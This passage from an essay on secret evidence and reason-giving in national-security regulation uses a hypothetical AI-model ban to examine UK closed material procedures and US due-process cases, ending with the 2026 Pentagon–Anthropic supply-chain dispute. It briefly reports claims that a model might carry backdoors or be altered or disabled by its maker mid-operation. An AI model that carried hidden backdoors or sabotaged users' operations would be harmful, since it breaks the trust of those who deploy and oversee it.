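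Written reasons also create expectations about the next case. Deeks imagines the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff releasing one wartime prisoner for a stated reason and then relying on the opposite reason in a similar case. Colleagues who had read both files would want an explanation. The files also last, so the people who write them have to consider that a leak, a records request or a later administration may reveal the contents.

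If the invented board wrote that the model's answer "appears in no published source", someone would have to search those sources. The board would also face awkward questions inside government if it later approved another company's model that gave the same answer.

Deeks cites some evidence that the prospect of giving reasons changes behaviour. Edward Stiglitz found that a duty to give reasons influenced how people allocated goods on behalf of others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people criticise their own reasoning in advance when they must answer to an audience whose views they don't know. When they know the audience's views, they tend to move towards those views. A board that always reports to the same sympathetic official would therefore gain much less from giving reasons than a board that cannot guess its reader's views.

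Deeks acknowledges that the reasons officials give in secret can be perfunctory, as when someone classifying a document cites only "section 1.4(b)" of the classification order. Insiders can also share a mistake, as when officials relied for several years on secret Justice Department memoranda that approved harsh interrogation methods. Deeks thinks that a badly reasoned secret decision may do more harm than an unexplained one, because colleagues treat it as a precedent and nobody outside can correct it. She also warns that hearing that agencies deliberate carefully may falsely reassure the public, which has little way to check.

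Internal criticism depends on colleagues who are free to disagree. DeRosa and Regan (2018), in *Deliberative Constitutionalism in the National Security Setting*, describe the Lawyers Group, in which lawyers from all the American national security agencies met under some administrations to discuss their advice to the president. DeRosa and Regan believe such a group can partly make up for missing public scrutiny, because its members must reason from rules and precedents when they make legal arguments. But they add that these lawyers have few peers with security clearance to consult and feel great pressure to approve a plan that policymakers think will save lives.

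That pressure may have grown. According to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*, the Georgetown professor Martin Lederman said at a September 2025 panel that intelligence staff under the Trump administration had to give the president the intelligence he wanted or be fired. He thought this stopped government lawyers from acting as a check. If he is right, a classified file could now contain reasons that nobody dared to question.

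### The prospect of review

Officials may take more care if they expect an outsider to review their decisions. Courts seldom overrule the American executive's national security policies, but Deeks (2013), in *The Observer Effect*, found that the government often made these policies more protective of people's rights when a court might soon review them.

The US executive branch repeatedly improved its procedures for reviewing the detention of people held in Afghanistan, although no court had ordered it to. It also set itself stricter conditions for invoking state secrets and for using secret evidence in deportation cases. Deeks acknowledges that courts were not the only influence on these policies, and she does not claim that the changes struck the ideal balance between security and liberty. The courts' influence also fades unless judges sometimes intervene.

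American officials who restrict AI models currently have little reason to worry about the courts, because judicial review of both Trump's order and export controls is limited. The observer effect, in which the prospect of court review changes how officials act, doesn't apply at all to deep secrets, because nobody knows to sue.

### Who can vouch for the overseers?

Citizens who cannot see a secret have to rely on judges, legislators and inspectors who can. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar points out that these overseers also work in secret. If a committee reads the board's file and announces that the refusal was justified, the public cannot check that conclusion or tell how carefully the committee read the file. A committee that disagreed with the board could not easily explain why without revealing the secret.

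Sagar concludes that democracies end up depending on officials who leak and journalists who publish. He is uneasy about this because leakers choose what to reveal and may have motives of their own. He would defend a leak only under strict conditions, including clear evidence of wrongdoing and no disproportionate threat to public safety. Leaking hazard information is riskier still, because an employee who leaks the board's transcript believing the danger is imaginary may be wrong about the biology, and the leak could then help someone cause harm.

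Gutmann and Thompson's discussion of experts suggests a partial answer. Citizens may rely on experts who explain the basis for their conclusions in terms citizens can understand, as long as citizens also have independent grounds for trust. These might be the experts' record of reliable judgments, or an arrangement that gives other experts reason to scrutinise their work.

The board's overseers could publish how often they overturn its decisions, although a low figure could mean either that the board is careful or that the overseers are timid. People would learn more from the overturned cases themselves. If an overseer finds that the "dangerous" answer came from a student textbook, the overseer can publish the case without harm, and outsiders can check the finding. The justified refusals would have to stay secret, so the public would see mainly the board's mistakes.

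AI can make overseers' work harder. Deeks's 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, is about the government's use of AI in national security, not its power over AI companies. An official in an agency whose work is hidden from the public may rely on a system that nobody understands. In an excerpt published by the Miller Center, *Losing public law values*, Deeks warns that government lawyers may not be able to tell what factors a system weighs or what data its makers trained it on. The invented board would face the same problem if it used one AI model to grade another's answers. Even a judge with clearance to read the entire file could discover that the crucial finding was a score no official could explain.

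In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that Congress should regulate high-risk systems through a statute modelled on the one for covert action. Her book also calls for an expert oversight board and for "radical transparency" about how agencies intend to use AI. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) doubts that legislators have the expertise to assess what agencies report, and thinks the agencies' public explanations could be boilerplate.

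But Patel also describes a precedent that bears on Sagar's problem. Congress required the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release. The redacted versions showed the public how some surveillance programmes worked, whether agencies had obeyed the court, and how the judges had reasoned.

### When only a cleared reviewer hears the reasons

Suppose the board must now defend its refusal only to one cleared reviewer. Of the four purposes of giving reasons, improving the decision is the one this secrecy weakens least. A reviewer who knows the science can make the board repeat a doubtful test. Privacy may even help, because people who argue in public tend to cling to their first position and prefer shallow arguments that please the audience, according to research surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the reviewer still lacks the company's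 knowledge of its own model.

Reviewing a secret reason can restrain abuse only if the reviewer is independent and can reverse the decision. Even then, the reason the board wrote down may not be its real one. A board that blocked a model to help a competitor would leave the competitor out of its file and write a plausible memorandum about biology instead. To catch this, the reviewer would need to see the files on other companies' models and ask why the board had let similar ones through.

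Secrecy does much more damage to respect for the person bound by the decision. Deeks quotes the legal scholar Mathilde Cohen, who says that public institutions issue something "akin to orders" when they give no reasons. The company is in that position here, because only the reviewer gets the explanation. A special advocate could speak for the company's interests in the closed hearing, but the company would still have no reason that it could accept, reject or learn from. The board could restore some of this respect by telling the company which standard it applied, whether the danger lay in biology or hacking, and why it could not say more. It can usually do that without describing the virus, unless the danger is an idea hazard.

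Citizens can debate the rule that allows the secrecy, the choice of reviewer and the reviewer's record, but they cannot judge this refusal itself. Gutmann and Thompson could accept that temporarily, provided people can challenge the evidence later. If the transcript stays dangerous for decades, that opportunity may never come, and the public will have to keep relying on the reviewer's word.

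## How does a closed material procedure work?

A reviewer's conclusion is more credible if the reviewer has heard someone argue against the government. In a British closed material procedure, the reviewer is a judge, and a special advocate makes that argument in private. If the hypothetical review board were British, the company would ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. The government would then have to decide what to do about the test transcript.

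### Leaving the evidence out

The older way to protect a secret in a British court is public interest immunity. A minister certifies that disclosing a document would harm the public interest. The judge, who may read the document in private, weighs that harm against the harm to justice of withholding it. If the judge upholds the claim, neither side can rely on the document, and the judge must decide the case as though it did not exist. The American state secrets privilege in *Reynolds* has a similar effect.

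Immunity causes few problems when the withheld document is barely relevant. In *Lt Col Ian Foxley v Ministry of Defence & Ors*, published by the National Archives, the judge upheld a claim to immunity in 2026 after a closed session. The case included serious allegations against the government. The judge could not fully explain the decision in open court, but said the material was "of marginal relevance" and that withholding it would not prejudice Foxley's claim.

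The board's transcript, by contrast, is the only evidence for the ban. Without it, the judge might quash the ban even though the model is dangerous, or might hold that the company had failed to prove the board wrong. Either result could be a mistake, but at least the board could not win by using a document that the company had never seen.

### Why judges would not create closed trials

The Supreme Court relied on that difference in *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011). Former Guantánamo Bay detainees had sued the intelligence services and several government departments, alleging that they were complicit in the men's detention and mistreatment. The government wanted to defend itself with secret evidence that the judge would see and the claimants would not. The parties settled before the Supreme Court heard the appeal, but the justices still ruled on the principle.

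Most of the justices held that a judge could not order a closed trial of an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament had authorised it. Lord Dyson accepted that courts can shape their own procedure, but said they cannot take away a basic part of a fair trial, such as the right to know and answer the other side's evidence. Public interest immunity does not affect that right, because nobody uses the withheld document as evidence. Parliament had already created closed hearings for particular kinds of case, such as deportation on national security grounds, and the justices thought Parliament should decide whether to extend them.

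Lord Kerr also doubted that a judge who saw more evidence would necessarily get closer to the truth. "Evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead," he wrote. The invented board's transcript could mislead in this way if it came from the wrong version of the model.

In a green paper later in 2011, the government replied that the alternative to a closed trial was often no trial at all. When the crucial evidence is secret, immunity can leave ministers unable to defend themselves, so they pay to settle claims they believe they could win. Claimants can also be denied a trial. In *Carnduff v Rock* (2001), a police informer sued for payment he said he was owed, and the Court of Appeal struck out the claim because no court could try it fairly without exposing sensitive police information. A closed procedure would at least produce a ruling on the facts.

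This argument is persuasive when the secret evidence is central and cannot be edited into a safe form, but less so as a description of litigation in general. Judges can often manage with redacted documents or a hearing closed only to the public, and in *Foxley* the court could do without the evidence.

A closed procedure also changes the government's incentives. Under immunity, ministers cannot rely on what they withhold, so they have a reason to disclose as much as they safely can. In a closed procedure, they can rely on a document without showing it to their opponent. Parliament accepted the government's case in 2013 despite such objections. *Statutory Secret Trials* (Graham, 2019) describes the procedure as extremely controversial and notes that academics have heavily criticised its extension to civil cases generally.

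### From application to judgment

The process begins with an application under section 6 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. A minister can apply without being a party, so the security minister could apply even if the company had sued only the board. Any party can also apply, and the court can act on its own initiative.

The judge must find both that someone would otherwise have to disclose sensitive material in the case and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The Act defines material as sensitive only if disclosing it would damage national security. A working method for spreading a virus would probably qualify, but a private laboratory's trade secrets would not do so merely because a competitor could profit from them.

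Before applying for a closed procedure, the minister must have considered claiming immunity, the older method. But WLR Daily's *CF v Security Service and others* (2013) reports that a court can allow the closed procedure before anyone has claimed immunity or a judge has ruled on a claim.

If the judge agrees, the court makes a declaration. The official notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* call this an "in principle" decision. It makes a closed procedure possible but does not yet permit the government to withhold any particular document. The court must review the declaration once the parties have finished disclosing documents, and can revoke it at any time.

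In England and Wales, the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the special advocate. At first the advocate can talk freely to the company and its lawyers. The company should use this time to explain anything that might matter, such as which versions of the model it sent for testing and which of the model's biology answers already appear in textbooks. It has to do this without knowing the board's evidence.

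Under Part 82 of the Civil Procedure Rules, once the government hands the advocate the closed material, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the company, and the government can object. The company's lawyers can still write to the advocate, who can acknowledge the letter but not answer it.

These rules prevent accidental leaks. Even a simple question like "Which version did you send in March?" could reveal what the evidence is about. But the answer may also expose the testers' mistake. "The client is flying blind," said Rona Bar-Isaac, a London lawyer who spoke to the news service ION Analytics about closed hearings in investment cases.

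The government next applies under section 8 for permission to withhold specific documents or passages. The judge hears this application without the company or its lawyers, and must grant permission if disclosure would damage national security. Under public interest immunity the judge could weigh that damage against fairness to the company, but section 8 does not allow this when the judge decides whether to release the document. The judge must still consider ordering a gist, and human rights law sometimes sets the minimum it must contain.

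If the judge refuses permission, the government can still withhold the document. But the judge may then stop the government from relying on it, or require the government to concede a point the document might have helped the company prove.

Much of the special advocate's work is trying to get closed material disclosed. The advocate may show that a supposedly secret fact is already public, or suggest wording that leaves out the dangerous part. In the invented case, the advocate might accept that the transcript must stay closed but argue that the company can safely learn the test date and model version. Those facts might let the company spot the testers' mistake.

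At the trial, the company's lawyers argue the open part of the case and then leave. In the closed session, the special advocate can question the government's witnesses and challenge their evidence. The judge usually writes an open judgment, which anyone can read, and a closed one, which only the court, the government's side and the special advocate can read. The company could therefore lose for reasons that appear only in the closed judgment.

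### A closed session that proved unnecessary

Ministers may believe that a secret document is essential when it is not. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The bank challenged the ban and lost in the High Court, where the judge gave both an open and a closed judgment. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2013, the Treasury asked the justices to read the closed one.

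No statute expressly gave the Supreme Court a closed procedure for such appeals. A majority inferred that the Court could use one because it had the power to hear appeals from partly closed judgments. The justices held a brief closed session without the bank and found that nothing in the closed judgment could have affected their reasoning. The Court ruled for the bank, holding that the Treasury had singled it out arbitrarily and had wrongly given it no chance to respond before imposing the ban.

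Lord Neuberger, then the Court's president, urged judges to be sceptical of such requests on appeal. An appeal court often decides points of law, so it needs secret evidence less than a trial judge does. But the Treasury had insisted that the material mattered, and the bank could not have disproved this. Lord Neuberger also said that a judge who relies on closed material should say as much about it as possible in the open judgment and identify which conclusions depend on it.

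### How often courts use the procedure

The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) covers the year from 25 June 2023 to 24 June 2024. Ministers made 37 applications for a declaration. The Northern Irish police, who were defending a damages claim, made the only other application. Courts made 28 declarations and revoked none. They made 22 of the declarations on that year's ministerial applications, three on earlier ones and three on their own initiative.

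Those figures make the procedure look more common in regulatory disputes than it is. At least 30 of the 37 ministerial applications arose from schemes for relocating Afghans to the UK. One of the Afghan claimants alleged that the government had applied a secret policy, so that dispute concerned an undisclosed standard as well as undisclosed evidence. In another case, the court refused a closed procedure and the claim continued in open court.

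Courts gave only two closed and three open judgments on the substance of a claim that year, all in Afghan cases. Many claims were still going on, and claimants had withdrawn some others. The number of declarations is therefore weak evidence of how often the government wins after a closed hearing.

The speed of the procedure varies widely. A court approved one application the day after the minister made it. In two Northern Irish claims over wrongful arrest, the police applied in January 2016, the court ruled on what they could withhold in June 2021, and the case was still unfinished in June 2024.

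### LetterOne and the broadband company

The closest British parallel to the invented case comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets a minister block or reverse a company purchase that creates a risk to national security. Officials assess the risk, often with secret advice, and the minister can leave sensitive reasons out of the order.

The investment group LetterOne was the first to challenge such an order through to judgment. In January 2021 the group bought a dormant company for £100 and turned it into Upp, which was building a broadband network in the east of England (Farbey, 2024, *LetterOne v SSBEIS*). A senior official had told the group beforehand that she "could not imagine" the minister intervening. But LetterOne's ultimate owners were Russian, and the UK sanctioned several of them after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

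In May 2022 the government told LetterOne only that the purchase might threaten national security. In October it sent a letter giving the gist of the risk, which came from who owned the growing network, and listing measures the minister was considering. LetterOne made three sets of written representations and met officials twice. It proposed barring its representatives from Upp's sensitive sites and data, and submitting to independent audits. On 19 December the minister ordered LetterOne to sell all of Upp, because the owners were vulnerable to pressure from the Russian state.

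LetterOne sued in January 2023. It accepted that there was some risk but argued that the lesser measures would have dealt with it. The government had not published any policy on how it would judge measures short of a sale.

The minister applied for a closed procedure in April 2023 and the court made a declaration in June, according to the Ministry of Justice's list. LetterOne's case was still undecided when the company sold Upp to Virgin Media O2 on 5 September, for less than the £143.7 million it had invested. The court did not rule until February 2024 on what the government could withhold.

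The dispute over disclosure brought information into the open. LetterOne received gists of three official assessments that it had not seen in any form before it sued. Mr Justice Swift criticised the government for at first laying these gists out to look like the original documents. He also asked the government for an open account of the role of the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's technical authority on computer security. LetterOne then learned that two senior experts at the centre had reviewed the lesser measures and concluded that these measures did not reduce the risk "in any meaningful way". Swift refused to order disclosure of the documents behind that conclusion.

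LetterOne argued that if officials could safely provide gists during the lawsuit, they could have done so before the decision, when LetterOne's answer might have changed the minister's mind. The Supreme Court had made a similar point in *Bank Mellat*. Farbey replied that the duty to be fair before a decision is narrower than the duty to disclose documents in a lawsuit. LetterOne had known the outline of the case, and had to show that the process was unfair, not just that a better one was possible.

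She dismissed the claim in November 2024, almost two years after the order. She said in her open judgment that she had reached her conclusions on the open evidence and that the closed material supported them. This was roughly what Lord Neuberger had asked for, because it let LetterOne know that it had not lost on secret evidence alone. LetterOne still could not check whether the closed material supported her conclusions as much as she thought.

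LetterOne faced the court's deference to the minister as well as secrecy. Farbey had read the closed evidence, but she did not think a court should make its own prediction about Russian influence. She gave considerable weight to the minister's judgment because he had access to expertise across government and was democratically accountable. When LetterOne complained that the investment unit handling its case had no technical expertise in broadband, she answered that the unit could consult people who had it. A judge reviewing the invented board's decision might likewise read the whole transcript and then defer to the board's biologists.

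LetterOne got permission to appeal only on whether the government owed it compensation beyond the sale price. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal dismissed that appeal too. Singh (2025) explained in *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* that the group had sold in the open market and kept the proceeds, and that Parliament had chosen not to guarantee compensation. The appeal judges did not read the closed judgment, and neither side asked them to.

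### The chip companies

Chinese investors who had bought a British semiconductor company brought the second challenge to reach judgment under the 2021 Act. Ashurst's *High Court rejects second judicial review challenge of NSIA final order* reports that the court rejected it in July 2025. The judge agreed that the government's order gave insufficient reasons, even though the regulations required them. But according to Paul, Weiss' *UK court confirms high bar to challenging government's FDI decisions*, the court held that Parliament had not intended this failure to make an order invalid, so a company can still have to sell when the government's reasons are inadequate.

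Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, has waited longest. In November 2022 the government ordered it to sell 86% of a semiconductor plant in Newport, Wales. According to The Stack, the published reasons included the risk that the plant would resume making a sensitive type of chip and that its location would give access to the expertise of nearby technology firms. Nexperia announced a legal challenge in January 2023, and the next month the minister applied for a closed material procedure.

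The Ministry of Justice's list shows no declaration in Nexperia's case by June 2024 and describes the case as ongoing. CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime* says LetterOne's was the only challenge a court had decided before the one in July 2025, so Nexperia's case still had no judgment by then. Silicon UK's *UK Approves Newport Wafer Fab Sale To US Vishay Intertechnology* reports that the government has meanwhile approved the plant's sale to the American company Vishay.

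## How much of the secret case must the affected party be told?

LetterOne could offer audits and limits on its own staff because the government had told it that the danger came from its owners. The invented company has read only the words "serious danger", so it doesn't know what to offer. Courts in Europe and America usually make governments disclose more than that before a secret case can succeed. But the minimum varies widely, from a fairly specific account of the allegations to whatever part of the file is unclassified.

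### Enough to answer the allegations

The strictest minimum for disclosure comes from cases about detention. After the September 2001 attacks, Britain held foreign terrorist suspects without charge, some for more than three years. A commission reviewed their detention partly on closed material, and special advocates represented them in the closed hearings. Eleven of the men took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *A v United Kingdom* (2009).

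The court accepted that a state may withhold evidence to protect national security, and that a special advocate can partly make up for this. But the advocate can do little if the detainee does not know what to tell them. The state must therefore tell the detainee enough about the allegations for him to instruct the advocate effectively. General assertions are not enough if the case depends on the closed material.

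One of the court's examples was an allegation that a man attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could answer with an alibi, or an innocent reason for being there, without learning who informed on him. Answering was harder for two of the applicants, whom the government accused of raising money for terrorism. It disclosed evidence about the money, such as large sums moving through one man's bank account, but not the evidence connecting the money to terrorism, which they needed to dispute. The court found that these two men and two others had no fair chance to answer, but that another five had been told enough.

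Later that year the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the same minimum to control orders in *AF (No 3)*. AF's order imposed a curfew and restricted whom he could meet, but did not imprison him. The government argued that a judge could dispense with disclosure if the secret case was so strong that nothing AF said could make a difference. The Law Lords disagreed. Lord Phillips cited an earlier judge's warning that cases that seem open and shut sometimes turn out not to be.

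A government that finds this minimum too dangerous can withdraw the evidence, and the Home Secretary revoked AF's order rather than tell him more. Lord Hoffmann had warned that the Strasbourg court's ruling might destroy the control order system. He thought the ruling was wrong but agreed that Britain had to follow it. The police can keep watching a suspect after his order lapses, but if the invented board withdrew its evidence, the company could release the model and nobody could recall it. That is a serious argument for a more flexible minimum in hazard cases.

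### When less is at stake

In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that Kashif Tariq had no automatic right to the level of detail that AF had received. Tariq was an immigration officer who lost his security clearance after the police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation. He sued for race and religious discrimination. The Home Office told him it worried that people close to him might press him to abuse his position, but it wanted to defend itself partly with closed material.

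The majority reasoned that AF's liberty was at stake, whereas Tariq was claiming damages over his job. They also relied on earlier Strasbourg cases about security vetting, where the court had accepted that applicants might learn very little about the case against them. The majority thought the process was fair enough in a case of this kind because an independent tribunal would see all the evidence and a special advocate would contest it.

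There is a good reason for the minimum to vary with the interest affected. Every extra detail disclosed carries some risk, and it is reasonable to expect a state to accept more risk to avoid jailing an innocent man than to avoid wrongly refusing someone a post. But Lord Kerr, the sole dissenter, thought that knowing the opposing case was essential to any fair trial. He had a point about accuracy, because a smaller penalty doesn't make an allegation easier to answer.

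The European Union's top court set its own minimum in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived in Britain for about fifteen years with his British wife and their children. In 2005 the government refused to let him back in after a trip abroad, and he lost his appeal for reasons given only in a closed judgment. The EU court held that the government must in any event tell him the "essence" of the grounds against him. The government had more room to withhold the underlying evidence, since disclosing it could expose sources or methods. The court took a similar approach to sanctions a few weeks later in the second *Kadi* judgment.

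The distinction between grounds and evidence works quite well for a man accused of belonging to a terrorist group, but less well for the invented company. "The model gives serious help with biological weapons" is arguably the essence of the board's grounds, but the testers' mistake would be in the evidence.

None of these cases was about permission to sell a product, so we can only infer where the company falls on the scale. It would probably have some right to a fair hearing. In *Benthem v Netherlands* (1985), a garage owner wanted a licence for a tank to supply liquefied petroleum gas to drivers, and the authorities thought it unsafe. The Strasbourg court held that he was entitled to an independent tribunal, because the licence determined whether he could carry on part of his business.

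How much the tribunal would have to tell the company is less certain. A company has no liberty to lose, so its position is closer to Tariq's than to AF's. But in 2010 the English Court of Appeal gave Bank Mellat the same minimum disclosure as AF, because the Treasury's ban harmed its business so severely. The company of sixty people, with one model and no other income, could argue that it resembles the bank. A large developer that has to delay one model among several would find that harder to argue, and might get only an outline like Tariq's.

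### The American right to the unclassified file

In American law, by contrast, a company must first show that it has lost life, liberty or property, which the Constitution bars the government from taking away without due process. If the company shows this, the judge weighs the importance of the loss, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interest in avoiding those safeguards.

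The leading case on companies is *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four businesses that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, investigated, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The government had not shown Ralls any of the evidence. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that Ralls should have had notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence.

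The European minimum requires a state to reveal enough of the secret case for the affected party to answer it, whereas *Ralls* covers only the part that was never secret. How much a company learns under *Ralls* therefore depends on how much of the file officials have classified. The right could be nearly worthless to the invented company, whose case rests on one classified test.

American appeals courts disagree about whether due process requires more. The D.C. Circuit has repeatedly held that due process does not entitle a party to classified evidence. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, went further in *Al Haramain v Department of the Treasury*, decided in 2011 and revised in 2012. The Treasury had frozen the assets of an Oregon charity over alleged links to terrorism. The court held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting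 a lawyer with security clearance read the evidence, unless this would have endangered national security. The charity still lost on this point because the judges had read the classified record and thought that better disclosure would not have changed the result. The Law Lords had rejected that reasoning in AF's case.

### Deciding without the secret filings

A court can sometimes avoid deciding how much the affected party must be told by ignoring the classified evidence. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok argued that the law violated free speech. The government defended the law partly with classified filings that neither TikTok nor its lawyers could read.

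The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Both said they had relied only on the public record. The Supreme Court thought it enough that TikTok collected sensitive data from some 170 million Americans and that Chinese law could compel ByteDance to hand over data. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not considered the secret filings. "Efforts to inject secret evidence into judicial proceedings present obvious constitutional concerns," he wrote. He acknowledged that secrecy might be justified in special cases but did not decide that question.

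TikTok could therefore read and dispute everything the judges relied on. But this approach depends on a public record strong enough to decide the case. It also depends on knowing the government's reasons, as a dispute over drones showed in August 2026.

The Pentagon listed the drone maker DJI as a "Chinese military company", which bars it from some government contracts. It gave DJI a report explaining why, but blacked out everything under the heading "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base". A trial judge upheld the listing without reading the hidden text, relying on arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report.

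In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to uphold the decision on the facts that the government's lawyers emphasised. American courts may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave, and the classified reason might have had nothing to do with those facts. The court sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the classified text, and left him to decide whether DJI or its lawyers should have some access to it.

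A judge can ignore secret evidence when the public evidence is sufficient, as in the TikTok case. But if the agency's reason for its decision is secret, a judge who ignores that reason may be upholding a decision the agency never made.

### Which companies have a right to notice

DJI also complained that the Pentagon had listed it without warning, and claimed that the stigma had largely shut it out of its business. The D.C. Circuit rejected this challenge because DJI remained the market leader after years on the list, and losing some customers was not enough to give it a right to due process.

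Four days later the D.C. Circuit (2026) ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors on the same list. Hesai argued that the listing damaged its reputation and also automatically disqualified it from some government contracts. The court agreed that this combination entitled Hesai to notice and a chance to respond before the Pentagon listed it again. DJI was disqualified from contracts too, but its lawyers had not properly raised that argument on appeal. Quinn Emanuel's *Litigator of the Week* (2026) notes that neither ruling took the company off the list.

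An American version of the invented company would face a similar obstacle. Ralls already owned the wind farm businesses when the president ordered it to sell them. The invented company owns its model but legally needs approval before releasing it, so the board could argue that the company never had a right to release it. The company's answer would depend on how the law is written. If the board must approve every model below a stated threshold, the company can claim that it is entitled to approval. If the board may refuse whenever it sees fit, the company probably has no such entitlement and may have no constitutional right to reasons. It might still argue that the refusal had destroyed its business, which would be more plausible for a company with one product than it was for DJI.

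### The two Anthropic rulings

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led to two rulings within a month on essentially the same decision. It began over Anthropic's contract terms, which did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and on 26 February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

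The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which send challenges to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled first, on 27 August, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after the public announcements. Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the memorandum. He warned that Claude could contain "backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation.

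Anthropic saw the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. It responded with statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. They explained that a deployed model does not change on its own and that Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. To change anything, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using. The government offered no contrary evidence.

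The government then changed its case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second statement that discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually said that access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name). They argued instead that Anthropic might slip something harmful into a future version.

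Lin found that this was true of many software suppliers and that only the Pentagon's distrust was specific to Anthropic. She noted that the day after the designation became final, Michael had told the company they were "very close" to a deal. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, exceeded the statute and denied the company due process. The risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which she thought Anthropic could easily have corrected if asked.

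The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in that case normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but an official can delay both if national security urgently requires immediate action. The majority held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving it a fair opportunity to contest them.

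The majority also relied on different facts. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. The judges had shown some sympathy for this view at the hearing in May, when Judge Neomi Rao described AI as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

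According to Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the action. The majority also rejected the free speech claim that Lin had accepted, noting that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public views for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term.

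On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

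### What disclosure changed

Neither case seems to have involved secret evidence. In San Francisco, the government put its entire record on the public docket, which made it hard to argue that secrecy had prevented it from warning Anthropic. The Washington docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* marks no filing as sealed or classified. Its last entry is from 26 August, so it is good evidence, but not proof, that the case involved no secret evidence.

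The San Francisco case shows how quickly a company can expose a mistake once it knows the reasons for a decision. Michael's memorandum came from a senior official responsible for the Pentagon's technology, and a judge reading it alone might well have deferred to him on backdoors. Anthropic knew how its own models worked and could explain why he was wrong. If the government had classified those four pages, his claim might have gone unchallenged.

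That month, a judge also temporarily blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company, on the Pentagon's Chinese military list after finding that all three of the Pentagon's reasons were factually deficient, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports.

But exposing a mistake does not guarantee a win. The Pentagon reconsidered Anthropic's designation in June and kept it. According to MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026), the Pentagon now said the designation had never depended on a particular understanding of Anthropic's access to deployed models, a claim Anthropic called implausible. Disclosure let Anthropic point out that the reasons had changed, but it could not stop the Pentagon from giving new ones.

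The two rulings also can't show how much disclosure helps a challenger, because Anthropic knew the reasons by the time it argued both cases, and it won one and lost the other on legal grounds. The statute Lin applied covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, which she thought could not describe a supplier that openly insisted on its contract terms. The statute the Washington court applied covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Restrictions that Anthropic had announced could count under that wording, even if there was no backdoor. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

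Neither court had to decide how to summarise a secret, either. The cases are good evidence for telling a company the reasons when nothing prevents it, but they offer little evidence of how well Anthropic would have done with a two-sentence gist.

### When a gist is too vague to answer

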